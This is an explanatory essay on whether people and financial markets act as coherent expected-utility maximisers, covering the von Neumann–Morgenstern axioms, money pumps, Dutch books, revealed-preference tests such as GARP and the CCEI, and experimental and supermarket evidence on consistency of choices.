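# Are financial markets and people coherent agents? The evidence, and what it means for idealised models of agency

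## What does it mean to call a person or a market a coherent agent?

In decision theory, a system is a coherent agent if we can assign a fixed number to every outcome so that the system always picks the option with the highest number, or the highest average number when it cannot be sure what an option will bring. Economists apply this description to shoppers and investors, philosophers apply it to the ideally rational person, and some AI researchers expect it to fit advanced machines. The usual defence of the description is that a system that does not fit it will either let other people take its money or throw away things it wants.

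Financial markets seem like a good test of that defence, because it is very hard to take money from them without risk. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth started from this observation. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell recall the question that prompted the work: "what's the utility function of the world's financial markets?" If a system that nobody can exploit must have a utility function (the list of numbers just described), then markets have one, and finding it ought to be a central task of economics. Yet Wentworth and Lorell report that most economists deny that real markets behave like a single maximiser. Either the economists have missed something very large, or being hard to exploit does not imply maximising something.

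### Preference, utility and expected utility

A preference is a comparison between two options. Most philosophers take it to be a judgement that one option is better than the other, while many economists take it to be only a disposition to choose. Only the economists' reading can apply to a market, because a market trades but does not make judgements.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. For choices without risk, any numbers in the right order will do. With risk, the size of the gaps also matters, because gambles are compared by their average utility. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, which is higher than the 2.5 average for an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. If the best outcome is numbered 10 instead of 5, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now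 has the higher average, 5 against 3.

So the numbers have to carry information about strength of preference, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to get it in 1926. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and ask her what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the consolation prize, would make a lottery exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If her answer is three in four, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. That weighted average is the lottery's expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the formula is

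EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so 1, 4 and 5 would serve for the three cities as well as 0, 3/4 and 1. Two people can give the same answers about the cities even if one would be overjoyed in Cardiff and the other merely less bored there. Traders' choices alone therefore don't provide a common scale for adding up their utilities across a market.

### The four axioms

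In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which patterns of preference such numbers can describe. They needed four conditions, or axioms. Below, A ≽ B means the person ranks A at least as high as B.

*Completeness* requires that for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, and if both hold, the two are exactly equal in value. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of someone who ranks neither an apple nor an orange above the other, but doesn't consider them equal either. If she valued them exactly equally, she would prefer the apple plus a penny to the orange. If she still can't rank them after the penny is added, she has a preferential gap, and completeness fails. The axiom is plausible for choices between investment portfolios, but much less plausible for a choice between teaching two more people to read and letting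 two more people live to sixty.

*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who breaks this rule. She cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she prefers the cup with less sugar in each pair. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she likes sweet coffee. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

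*Independence.* If A ≽ B, then a chance p of A, with C otherwise, ranks at least as high as the same chance of B, with C otherwise. Someone who would rather spend Saturday at the beach than at a museum should still plan for the beach if there is an even chance her boss will call her in to work. The chance of work is the same under both plans, so it gives her no reason to switch. Most people find this obvious in the abstract, but in the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais found choices in which many of them violate it.

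*Continuity.* If A ≽ B ≽ C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. However bad C is, a small enough chance of it must be worth taking to get A. Many people would deny this if C is death and A is a gain of $10. Yet most of them would cross a road to fetch their own $10 note, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and crossing carries a tiny chance of being killed by a car.

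Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the probabilities are known and that the person has preferences over every lottery over a finite set of outcomes. They proved that her preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as she does. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage went further by dropping the assumption that the probabilities are known. He assumed that a person ranks every possible way of attaching outcomes to states of the world, such as rain and no rain. He also assumed that her ranking obeys six axioms, the first of which requires it to be complete and transitive. He proved that she then chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities, which he took to be her beliefs. The ranking is very demanding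 because it must include absurd options, such as an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

Expected utility is still the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four standing challenges to it: infinite value, goods that people cannot compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. These map fairly well onto the axioms, with incomparable goods challenging completeness, infinite value challenging continuity, and some kinds of risk aversion challenging independence.

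### From axioms to losses

Both theorems are representation theorems, which connect a set of axioms to the existence of a set of numbers. Neither shows that people who break the axioms lose money. If someone breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, their theorem implies only that no utility function describes her. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that theorems of this kind cannot justify the rule that people should maximise expected utility. Even someone who finds that claim too strong needs a separate argument to show that people who violate the axioms are worse off.

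The best-known argument for coherence is the money pump. In Gustafsson's version, set in 1955, a dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post because it brings more prestige for a slightly lower salary, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. The candidate pays to move from full to assistant professor, then to associate, then back to full. They end up with the original offer and $60 poorer, and the same preferences would lead them to make the same trades again.

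This argument is weak as it stands, because a candidate who knows which trades will be offered can avoid completing the cycle. Once in the associate post, the candidate would pay to return to the full professorship. Moving to the associate post therefore means ending up back at the full professorship with $60 less, so the candidate does better to take the assistant post and stop there.

Gustafsson repairs the argument by asking for the money at the start. The dean now announces three offers, each of which lapses if the candidate accepts an earlier one:

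- pay $20 and keep the full professorship for good;
- swap the full professorship for the associate post, free;
- swap the full professorship for the assistant post, free.

The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer. If offered the assistant post, the candidate would take it. Refusing the associate post would therefore lead to the assistant post, and of those two the candidate would choose the associate post. So at the start, the candidate expects to end up with the associate post unless they pay $20 to keep the full professorship, and they pay. Refusing all three offers would have kept the full professorship for free, but the candidate's foresight leads them to pay.

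The repaired pump works only if a strict preference is worth some small payment and the candidate looks only at the options still ahead, rather than settling on a plan and sticking to it. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if there is some possible situation in which they would make a person pay for what she could have kept for free, so it doesn't matter whether anyone is likely to meet such a dean. That may be the right view of rationality, but it can't be used to predict who will lose money. Gustafsson thinks that pumps of this general kind support transitivity, independence and completeness, although the pump for completeness is the contested one. He finds only an "almost" money pump for continuity.

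A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to someone with incoherent beliefs, much as a money pump guarantees a loss to someone with incoherent preferences. Suppose someone acts as if rain tomorrow were 60 per cent likely and no rain were also 60 per cent likely. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does not. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If she instead priced each ticket at 45 cents, and were as willing to sell as to buy, the bookmaker would buy both from her for 90 cents and collect a dollar. She avoids a sure loss as both buyer and seller only if her two prices add up to exactly a dollar.

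The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that whenever betting odds break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that odds obeying those laws leave no such set, given suitable limits on the bets allowed. But a person whose odds break the laws can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and a confused bookmaker who takes the wrong side would give her a sure profit. A Dutch book also doesn't test whether her preferences are consistent. Someone with coherent probabilities for the weather can still prefer one job offer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

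The argument also assumes that a person buys and sells at the same price, which no sensible dealer does. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains and another pays $1 if it doesn't, and a dealer buys either for 45 cents and sells either for 60. A customer loses 20 cents by buying both tickets from the dealer, or 10 cents by selling both to the dealer. Nobody can make a sure profit from this dealer, but the dealer's prices don't determine a single probability of rain.

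### Dominated strategies

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is the standard popular statement of the case for expected utility. Its central idea is the dominated strategy, which is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Yudkowsky's Alice begins with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. Without trading, she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges, so she did worse however much she likes oranges. Her trades also don't all make sense at any single rate of exchange between apples and oranges. Yudkowsky argues that this holds generally, so that whenever no consistent set of values fits an agent's choices, the agent is giving up something it wants. He extends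 the argument to advanced machine intelligence, which he expects to look to humans like an expected-utility maximiser.

Yudkowsky calls his examples intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. He points to the complete class theorem as the actual theorem.

That theorem goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947). Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) gives a short proof for the simplest case, which has finitely many states of the world and actions, a numerical score for every action in every state, and policies that may choose actions at random. If no alternative to a policy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, then the policy maximises expected score for some assignment of probabilities to the states. Conversely, if a policy maximises expected score and every state has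 a probability above zero, then it has no such alternative.

A street seller facing Demski's payoffs illustrates why. Ice cream earns 10 in sun and 1 in rain, umbrellas earn 1 in sun and 10 in rain, and newspapers earn 2 either way. No probability of rain makes newspapers the best choice, because the better of ice cream and umbrellas always has expected earnings of at least 5.5. A seller who tosses a coin between ice cream and umbrellas also expects 5.5 whatever the weather, which beats newspapers. As Demski remarks, this is a friendlier argument than a money pump, because the seller is shown her mistake by being offered something better instead of by losing money.

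Unlike the other two theorems, this one is about waste, and it is the strongest of the three for Yudkowsky's purpose. But it starts from a score for every action in every state, so the seller already ranks everything within each state. It cannot show that a system without such a ranking must acquire one. It is also about choices, not the preferences behind them. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, points out that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility and still always choose as if she were maximising it.

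### Being unexploitable and taking every sure gain

Defenders of coherence often confuse two ways of doing badly. A system is exploitable if an outsider can extract a sure profit from it, as the dean and the bookmaker do. A system can also pass up a sure gain, possibly without any outsider profiting.

Yudkowsky gives an example of this too. Someone splits the future into three cases (a coin lands heads, it lands tails, or anything else happens) and gives them probabilities that add up to only 0.9. A friend offers her 1.1 apples in each of the three cases in return for one apple now. She values the offer at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 apples and turns it down. She keeps her apple but misses a guaranteed gain of a tenth of an apple.

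Groups can do the same even when every member is coherent. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any swap. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy; David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They start with mushroom, which they can swap only for anchovy, and they can then swap anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap because he knows David would veto the second. So they keep the mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni. No outsider can money-pump the pair, because they accept only swaps that leave both better off and so never return to a pizza they gave up. Wentworth and Lorell think a contract signed beforehand would help the pair.

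Every exploited system misses a sure gain, since it could have refused the trades. But a system can miss a sure gain without being exploited, so being unexploitable is a weaker condition than never missing a sure gain. It can be very weak, since a person who refuses every trade is unexploitable no matter how inconsistent her preferences are. So when economists find that nobody can make riskless profits in a market, that is a much weaker result than showing that the market acts like one agent with one utility function.

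This leaves two questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether people and markets meet these conditions, which can be tested with choice experiments, shopping records and prices. The second is whether it matters if they do not. A shopper may break transitivity every week, never meet anyone like the dean, and still buy roughly what a model of a coherent shopper predicts. Even if a market is impossible to money-pump, its traders may be stuck, like John and David, with something none of them wanted.

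## How can incoherence be measured in observed choices?

The axioms of expected utility concern a person's ranking of every option she might face, but an observer typically sees only a short list of what she bought and at what prices. Such a list can't test every axiom, because continuity has no consequences for a finite set of choices, as Andrews points out in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). Economists have nevertheless worked out exactly which lists could have come from a coherent agent, and several ways to measure how far the other lists depart from coherence.

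### Revealed preference

If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second was cheaper, she reveals that she likes the first more, provided she always has a use for leftover money.

Suppose a shopper has $10 a week for apples and bread. In week 1 an apple costs $1 and a loaf $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. In week 2 an apple costs $2 and a loaf $1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each basket cost $10 when she bought it and would have cost $8 in the other week. So each week she turned down the other basket although it was $2 cheaper, and no utility function can rank each basket above the other.

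Contradictions can also run through longer cycles, with A revealed better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids cycles of every length. Write xₜ for the basket in purchase t, pₜ for the prices, and pₜ·xₛ for the cost of basket xₛ at those prices. Basket xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, and revealed preferred to it if a chain of direct comparisons leads from one to the other. GARP is the condition that

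if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, then pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ.

In words, a basket she has revealed to be at least as good must not have been cheaper than the one she bought instead.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that three statements about a finite list of purchases are equivalent:

- the purchases satisfy GARP;
- there are numbers uₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ above zero, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ) for every pair of purchases;
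- some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the quantity of goods makes every purchase the best she could afford (concave means, roughly, that extra goods bring diminishing returns).

Here uₜ is the utility of basket t, and λₜ is the value of an extra dollar to the shopper when she bought it. In the example above, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

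If a shopper's purchases pass GARP, she could be maximising some utility function. Usually many functions fit the purchases, so an observer can't tell from the pass what she wants. Andrews stresses that no further test of the same purchases could then reject utility maximisation.

A failure also gives some information about which axiom the shopper violated. Someone who could rank every pair of baskets and always bought a top-ranked one would never contradict herself over a single pair. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a two-basket contradiction like this shopper's as a failure of completeness. If her only contradictions are longer cycles, her preferences may be complete, but they can't be both complete and transitive.

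### How large is the violation?

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, and a shopper who misreads one price label may fail. Afriat's efficiency index, the CCEI, measures how badly. It weakens the test by counting xₜ as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if xₛ would have cost at most a fraction e of what she spent:

pₜ·xₛ ≤ e × (pₜ·xₜ)

The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which no contradiction remains:

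CCEI = sup{e between 0 and 1 : the purchases satisfy GARP weakened by e}

In the example, she spent $10 when the rejected basket cost $8. The contradiction disappears once e drops below 0.8, so the index is 0.8.

Many empirical papers would describe this shopper as wasting 20 per cent of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste only makes sense relative to some goal, and no utility function fits her purchases. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index more carefully, in terms of spending more than she needs to reach a given level of utility. An index of 0.8 means that, according to some utility function, she could never have bought a better basket with 80 per cent of what she spent. No utility function makes this true of a higher percentage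 across all her purchases.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead calculate what a trader could take from her. Suppose the trader starts with 2 apples and 4 loaves. In week 1 he sells them to the shopper for $10 and buys 4 apples and 2 loaves elsewhere for $8. In week 2 he sells her those for $10 and buys back his original stock for $8. He has made $4 from her $20 of spending. For a cycle of n purchases, the money pump index is

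MPI = Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ

where both sums run from k = 1 to n and the basket after the last is the first again. Here it is 4/20, or 0.2. The trader is fictional, and Echenique, Lee and Shum take no side on whether real traders would drive such shoppers out of the market.

In this example the money pump index is exactly one minus the CCEI, but only because the two weeks mirror each other. The CCEI depends on the smallest proportional saving in a cycle, while the money pump index adds up all the savings. With numbers filled in, one of Echenique, Lee and Shum's examples has purchases costing $0.10, $0.10 and $1. For each of the first two, the next basket in the cycle would have cost the same, and for the third it would have cost one cent. Weakening the test by any amount breaks the two ties, and therefore the cycle, so the CCEI is 1, the highest possible score. Yet a trader could take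 99 cents of the $1.20. A CCEI of 1 therefore doesn't quite guarantee that GARP holds, although Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if prices are drawn at random from a continuous range.

Both measures can also fail to reflect how often someone is inconsistent. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice shops with one set in nine periods out of ten, and Bob switches every period. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, so the index can't distinguish them, though it would be natural to call Alice more rational.

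The money pump index also has the practical drawback that its mean or median over a shopper's violations is computationally hard to find, as *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: A Comment* (Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues, 2013) showed. With 26 purchases there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. The most a trader could extract in total is much easier to find. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) calculates it with a simple linear program, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints.

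They also show that a trader can sometimes profit from a shopper who passes GARP. Suppose she buys one unit each of two festive foods at $1 a unit, then two units of each in the festive season at $2 a unit. A trader who stocks up early and sells to her later makes $2 overall. She passes GARP because she couldn't have afforded the larger basket with what she spent the first time. The trader loses money in the first round and more than makes it back in the second, and GARP rules out only pumps in which he loses money in no round. It's hard to see anything irrational in wanting more food at a festival, so a trader's profit is not by itself proof of incoherence.

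### Measuring incoherent beliefs

An observer can test beliefs, which shopping records don't reveal, by collecting a person's stated probabilities and looking for a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite list of such probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if it can be extended to a full set that obeys the usual laws of probability.

The size of the worst Dutch book gives a measure. Let p(Eᵢ) be the stated probability of event Eᵢ, and let a bettor place a stake bᵢ on it, where a negative stake is a bet against. In state ω the bet earns him bᵢ(1 − p(Eᵢ)) if Eᵢ happens and −bᵢp(Eᵢ) if it doesn't. The largest sure loss, in the form Andrews gives, is

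L(p) = max over b of [ min over ω of Σ bᵢ(1[Eᵢ happens in ω] − p(Eᵢ)) ], subject to Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

where 1[…] equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The bettor picks stakes to make his worst case as good as possible, and the limit on total stakes stops him scaling up without end. This is also a linear program, and L(p) is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

For the person who gave both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6, L is 0.1, which is the bookmaker's sure profit of 20 cents divided by the $2 staked on the two tickets. The program also detects less obvious mistakes. If she gives rain a probability of 0.3 and rain with wind 0.4, the bookmaker can bet on rain and against rain with wind, and L is 0.05.

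A score of zero does not show that someone's probabilities are accurate, because a person who is certain that it will snow in the Sahara every day can still have coherent probabilities.

### Testing beliefs and tastes together

A person can have coherent probabilities and pass GARP without choosing by expected utility. In 2015 Echenique and Kota Saito found the exact test for whether choices among uncertain payoffs fit expected utility when the observer doesn't know the person's beliefs.

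In a hypothetical experiment, an investor must spend a fixed budget in each of two rounds on claims that pay $1 if it rains and claims that pay $1 if it stays dry. In the first round she has $3, and rain claims cost 60 cents and dry claims 30 cents. She buys 4 rain claims and 2 dry ones. In the second round she has $6 and the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 rain claims and 8 dry ones. She passes GARP, because she couldn't have afforded the second portfolio in the first round.

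But if she is risk-averse, no fixed belief about the weather explains both purchases. A risk-averse person values an extra dollar no more when she is due $4 than when she is due $2. So if she buys more rain claims than dry claims when rain claims cost twice as much, she must think rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. By the same reasoning, her second purchase makes sense only if she thinks dry weather at least twice as likely as rain.

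Echenique and Saito's axiom turns this reasoning into a general test. List pairs of payoffs from the data, with the larger payoff of each pair on the left. Choose the pairs so that every state of the world appears as often on the left as on the right, and so does every purchase. The axiom is that in any such list,

∏ (price of the left payoff / price of the right payoff) ≤ 1.

The balancing cancels the unknown probabilities and the unknown value of money at each purchase. This leaves only diminishing returns, which imply that larger payoffs must on the whole be cheaper. The investor's first purchase gives the pair 4 in rain over 2 in dry weather, and her second gives 8 in dry weather over 4 in rain. The product is 60/30 × 60/30 = 4, so she fails the axiom. Echenique and Saito proved that a person's choices satisfy the axiom if and only if some probabilities and some concave, increasing utility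 function for money explain all of them.

If a fair coin replaces the weather, with heads for rain and tails for dry, the investor's first purchase looks much worse. She spent $3 on a gamble that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails. She could have had the same chances of the same amounts for $2.40 by buying 2 heads claims and 4 tails claims. Her choice is dominated, yet her CCEI is still 1, because GARP treats money on heads and money on tails as two different goods, like apples and bread, and doesn't use their equal probabilities. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) found many real people with a perfect CCEI whose choices were far from consistent with expected utility.

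They argue that the CCEI can't be repaired for this purpose, because it works by shrinking budgets. Expected utility depends on how a person responds to relative prices, and shrinking a budget leaves those unchanged. Their own measure, e\*, works on the odds instead. Suppose that at each purchase k the person acts on slightly wrong probabilities μᵏ in place of the true ones μ\*. For every pair of states s and t, her error must stay within the limits

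1/(1 + e) ≤ (μᵏₛ/μᵏₜ) / (μ\*ₛ/μ\*ₜ) ≤ 1 + e

and e\* is the smallest e for which expected utility then explains all her choices. For the coin investor e\* is 1, because she has to treat heads as twice as likely as tails at her first purchase and half as likely at her second. Echenique, Imai and Saito prove that the number comes out the same if she gets the probabilities right but misperceives the prices (here, seeing 60 cents and 30 cents as equal), or if her utility is subject to random shocks of the same relative size.

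This seems a much better measure of consistency with expected utility than the CCEI, but one very bad choice can determine the whole score, so its inventors recalculated it without each person's worst one or two choices. It also assumes risk aversion, so a coherent person who likes risk can score badly. Echenique's survey *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) describes a method by Matthew Polisson and coauthors that drops this assumption by checking whether suitable utilities exist for just the amounts of money in the data.

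### Could random choices pass?

Passing a test of coherence is weak evidence of coherence if almost anyone would pass. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) recounts that in 1962 Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random from what they can afford. In 1987 Stephen Bronars used such consumers to measure a test's power, which is how often they fail it.

The apples-and-bread example is a weak test by this standard. If the goods are divisible, a shopper who chooses at random violates GARP only if she buys fewer than 3⅓ apples in week 1, when apples are cheap, and fewer than 3⅓ loaves in week 2, when bread is cheap. Each has a one in three chance, so she passes eight times out of nine even though she has no preferences.

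A test's power to detect incoherence varies greatly with its design. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) reports that random choices would pass one of its partial tests about 43 per cent of the time and one of its full tests about once in ten million tries. Power also depends on the budgets. If the shopper had $10 in week 1 and $100 in week 2, she couldn't have afforded her second basket in week 1, so no pair of purchases that used up both budgets could violate GARP.

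Adding goods makes consistency easier, as Crawford and Tian (2026) show in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*. In their example with two budgets, about 82 per cent of possible choices satisfy GARP with two goods and about 95 per cent with three. They prove that if the number of purchases stays fixed, the share that violates GARP shrinks exponentially as goods are added, as long as relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying.

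Random choosers rarely violate GARP when there are many goods, because every violation includes at least one basket that was also affordable at prices that were higher on average across goods. That is possible only if the shopper concentrated her spending on the goods that were cheaper at those prices. Random spending often tilts that way when there are two goods, but with hundreds it is spread thinly over almost everything, much as a thousand coin tosses almost never come up 70 per cent heads. So a household that passes GARP on a few months of detailed supermarket records has given very little evidence of coherence. A fairer score subtracts the pass rate of random choosers from the pass rate of real ones.

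### Does everything maximise something?

A utility function that gives every basket the same number fits any purchases, because no basket the shopper could have bought was better than the one she chose. Afriat's theorem excludes this function by requiring that more is better. But the apples-and-bread shopper's choices can also be made consistent by treating bread in week 1 and bread in week 2 as different goods, since she then never faced the same choice twice.

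The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the extreme case, in which an outcome is an entire history of the universe. Any system then maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history its behaviour produces and 0 to every other history. So if nothing limits what counts as an outcome, the claim that a system maximises expected utility is true of all systems and can't be used to predict what any of them will do. Shah is criticising the argument that an AI system must be dangerous simply because it is intelligent and therefore coherent. He thinks this argument needs further premises about the world or the system's goals.

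John Wentworth replied that the coherence theorems are trivial only if they are given trivial outcomes. They start from resources, such as money or energy, that a system can spend on whatever else it wants. A system that wastes them through a dominated strategy isn't maximising expected utility in the sense the theorems use. His example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which must find food using limited energy. Once energy is chosen as the resource, the claim that the bacterium is coherent could turn out to be false. Wentworth adds that the trick with histories works less well if we also know what a system would do in other circumstances.

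The two disagree less than it first appears. Shah accepts that the resources are often obvious for a particular system, and that the theorems then have real content. He still rejects the abstract argument, which doesn't specify any resources. That seems right, and his objection therefore doesn't apply to revealed preference tests, because the experimenter specifies the goods and prices, and assumes that more is better, before seeing any choices.

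It also means that GARP tests these assumptions together with coherence. The apples-and-bread shopper may have had guests in week 1 who eat a lot of bread. If the experimenter recorded from the start which weeks had guests, the test can allow for them and the shopper could still fail it. An experimenter who considers guests only after seeing the purchases could use them to explain away any shopper's choices.

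## Are people's everyday choices consistent?

Most people come close to passing GARP, though only a minority pass it exactly. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested 1,182 adults from an internet panel representative of the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person chose 25 times how to divide points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to do so. The exchange rate between the accounts changed at random, so giving up a point in one account might add half a point to the other in one round and two points in the next. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the participant 25 euro cents for each point in the winning account.

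The average CCEI was 0.881, so budgets would have to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove a person's contradictions. Scores varied a lot in the distribution that Silverman (2015) presented. The median was 0.930, and a quarter of people scored 0.998 or more, which is almost perfect, but a tenth scored 0.676 or less.

Older people, people on low incomes, people with less education and women scored lower on average. The largest gap was between old and young, at 5.1 percentage points of budget, and the gap between low and high incomes was 3.3 points. Both are small compared with the standard deviation of 14 points across individuals, so age and income are weak predictors of how consistent any one person is. People with higher scores also tended to be wealthier. In an earlier laboratory version, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 over 50 choices, although people who make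 more choices have more chances to contradict themselves.

These scores overstate people's coherence, because GARP doesn't test whether their choices make sense given that the accounts had equal chances. Choi and colleagues therefore added a mirror image of each person's 25 choices, with the accounts and their prices swapped. Anyone who had put more points into the more expensive account was then inconsistent with their own mirrored choices, and the average score fell to 0.733. Many people who looked nearly coherent were therefore choosing gambles that were worse than others they could afford.

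### Supermarket shopping

Echenique and colleagues tested real purchases, using two years of checkout records from 494 households who shopped at four supermarkets in a Midwestern American city. They grouped the food by brand and by four-week period, which gave 26 baskets per household. Of the 494 households, 396 violated GARP. Most violations were small. The money pump index was typically about 6 per cent of food spending, or $12.80 a month for a household with the average food bill of $213, and few households had an index above 10 per cent. Older, poorer and less educated households again did worse, and so did smaller ones.

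Almost all of these households contradicted themselves over a single pair of baskets. When Echenique and colleagues extended the search to cycles of three and four baskets, they found only one more inconsistent household. If a two-basket contradiction counts as a failure of completeness, as *Ever since Ellsberg* proposes, the supermarket data contain much more evidence against completeness than against transitivity.

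But the contradictions may not be real. The records contain shelf prices, and households paid a different price for about one purchase in seven, mainly because they used coupons. Echenique and colleagues found that coherent households could have produced every one of these violations if the recorded prices contained errors about as large as the coupon discounts. About 5 per cent of the violations became too large to explain only when the assumed errors were cut to a fifth of that size. However, the test rejects coherence less often than it should, so this shows only that the households might be coherent.

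They also checked whether tastes had changed, since that could make a sensible household fail the test. Ice cream was the obvious candidate, but contradictions between summer and winter were no larger than those between winter and spring.

When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that split the same budgets at random, only three or four out of 494 violated GARP. If we subtract the random pass rate from the real one, as the previous section suggested, the real households score about 79 percentage points below chance. A real household buys only a few brands, and may buy a lot of coffee one month and none the next. These lumpy purchases probably create many small contradictions that random spending avoids, which makes random spending a poor benchmark for this dataset.

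### Do people choose in circles?

The classic evidence against transitivity comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five lotteries, running from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. Each step along the list took 25 cents off the prize and added 1/24 to the chance of winning. Tversky expected some people to ignore this small difference in chances when they compared neighbouring lotteries, and to choose the bigger prize. He expected the same people to notice the larger difference between the first and last lotteries, and to choose the better chance. They would then prefer each lottery to the next one on the list but the last to the first, which violates transitivity.

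*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tversky tested this. Eighteen students took a pretest, and he invited back the eight who showed the expected pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose 20 times from each of the ten possible pairs of lotteries.

The eight students Tversky tested didn't always give the same answer to the same question, which is why transitivity is so hard to test. He counted a student as preferring A to B if she chose A at least half the time, and checked whether these majority preferences were transitive, a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. He found significant violations in five of the students. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found a mistake in his statistical test, and when they corrected it, only one student's violations were still significant.

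Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to counting majorities at all. In their example, a PhD supervisor meets her student at the alumni centre, the library or the coffee shop. Given any two of these, she always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching that day. From nearest to farthest, the order is alumni centre, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni centre on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni centre, library on Fridays. Over many weeks, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. Her majority choices form a circle, although she ranked the places by distance every time. Researchers who pool answers from different people can create the same illusion of inconsistency, a problem that *Collective Choice May Tell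 Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* describes more generally.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore allow a person to have a different ranking each time she chooses, as long as every ranking is transitive. If P(A,B) is the probability that she chooses A over B, this implies that

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

To see why, take any single ranking and count each term as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C, and the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If either of the first two comparisons fails, the sum is still at most 1, so no average of such sums can exceed 1.

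The supervisor scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she just passes. Someone who picks A over B and B over C each 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time, scores 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1 and fails, although his majority choices are transitive.

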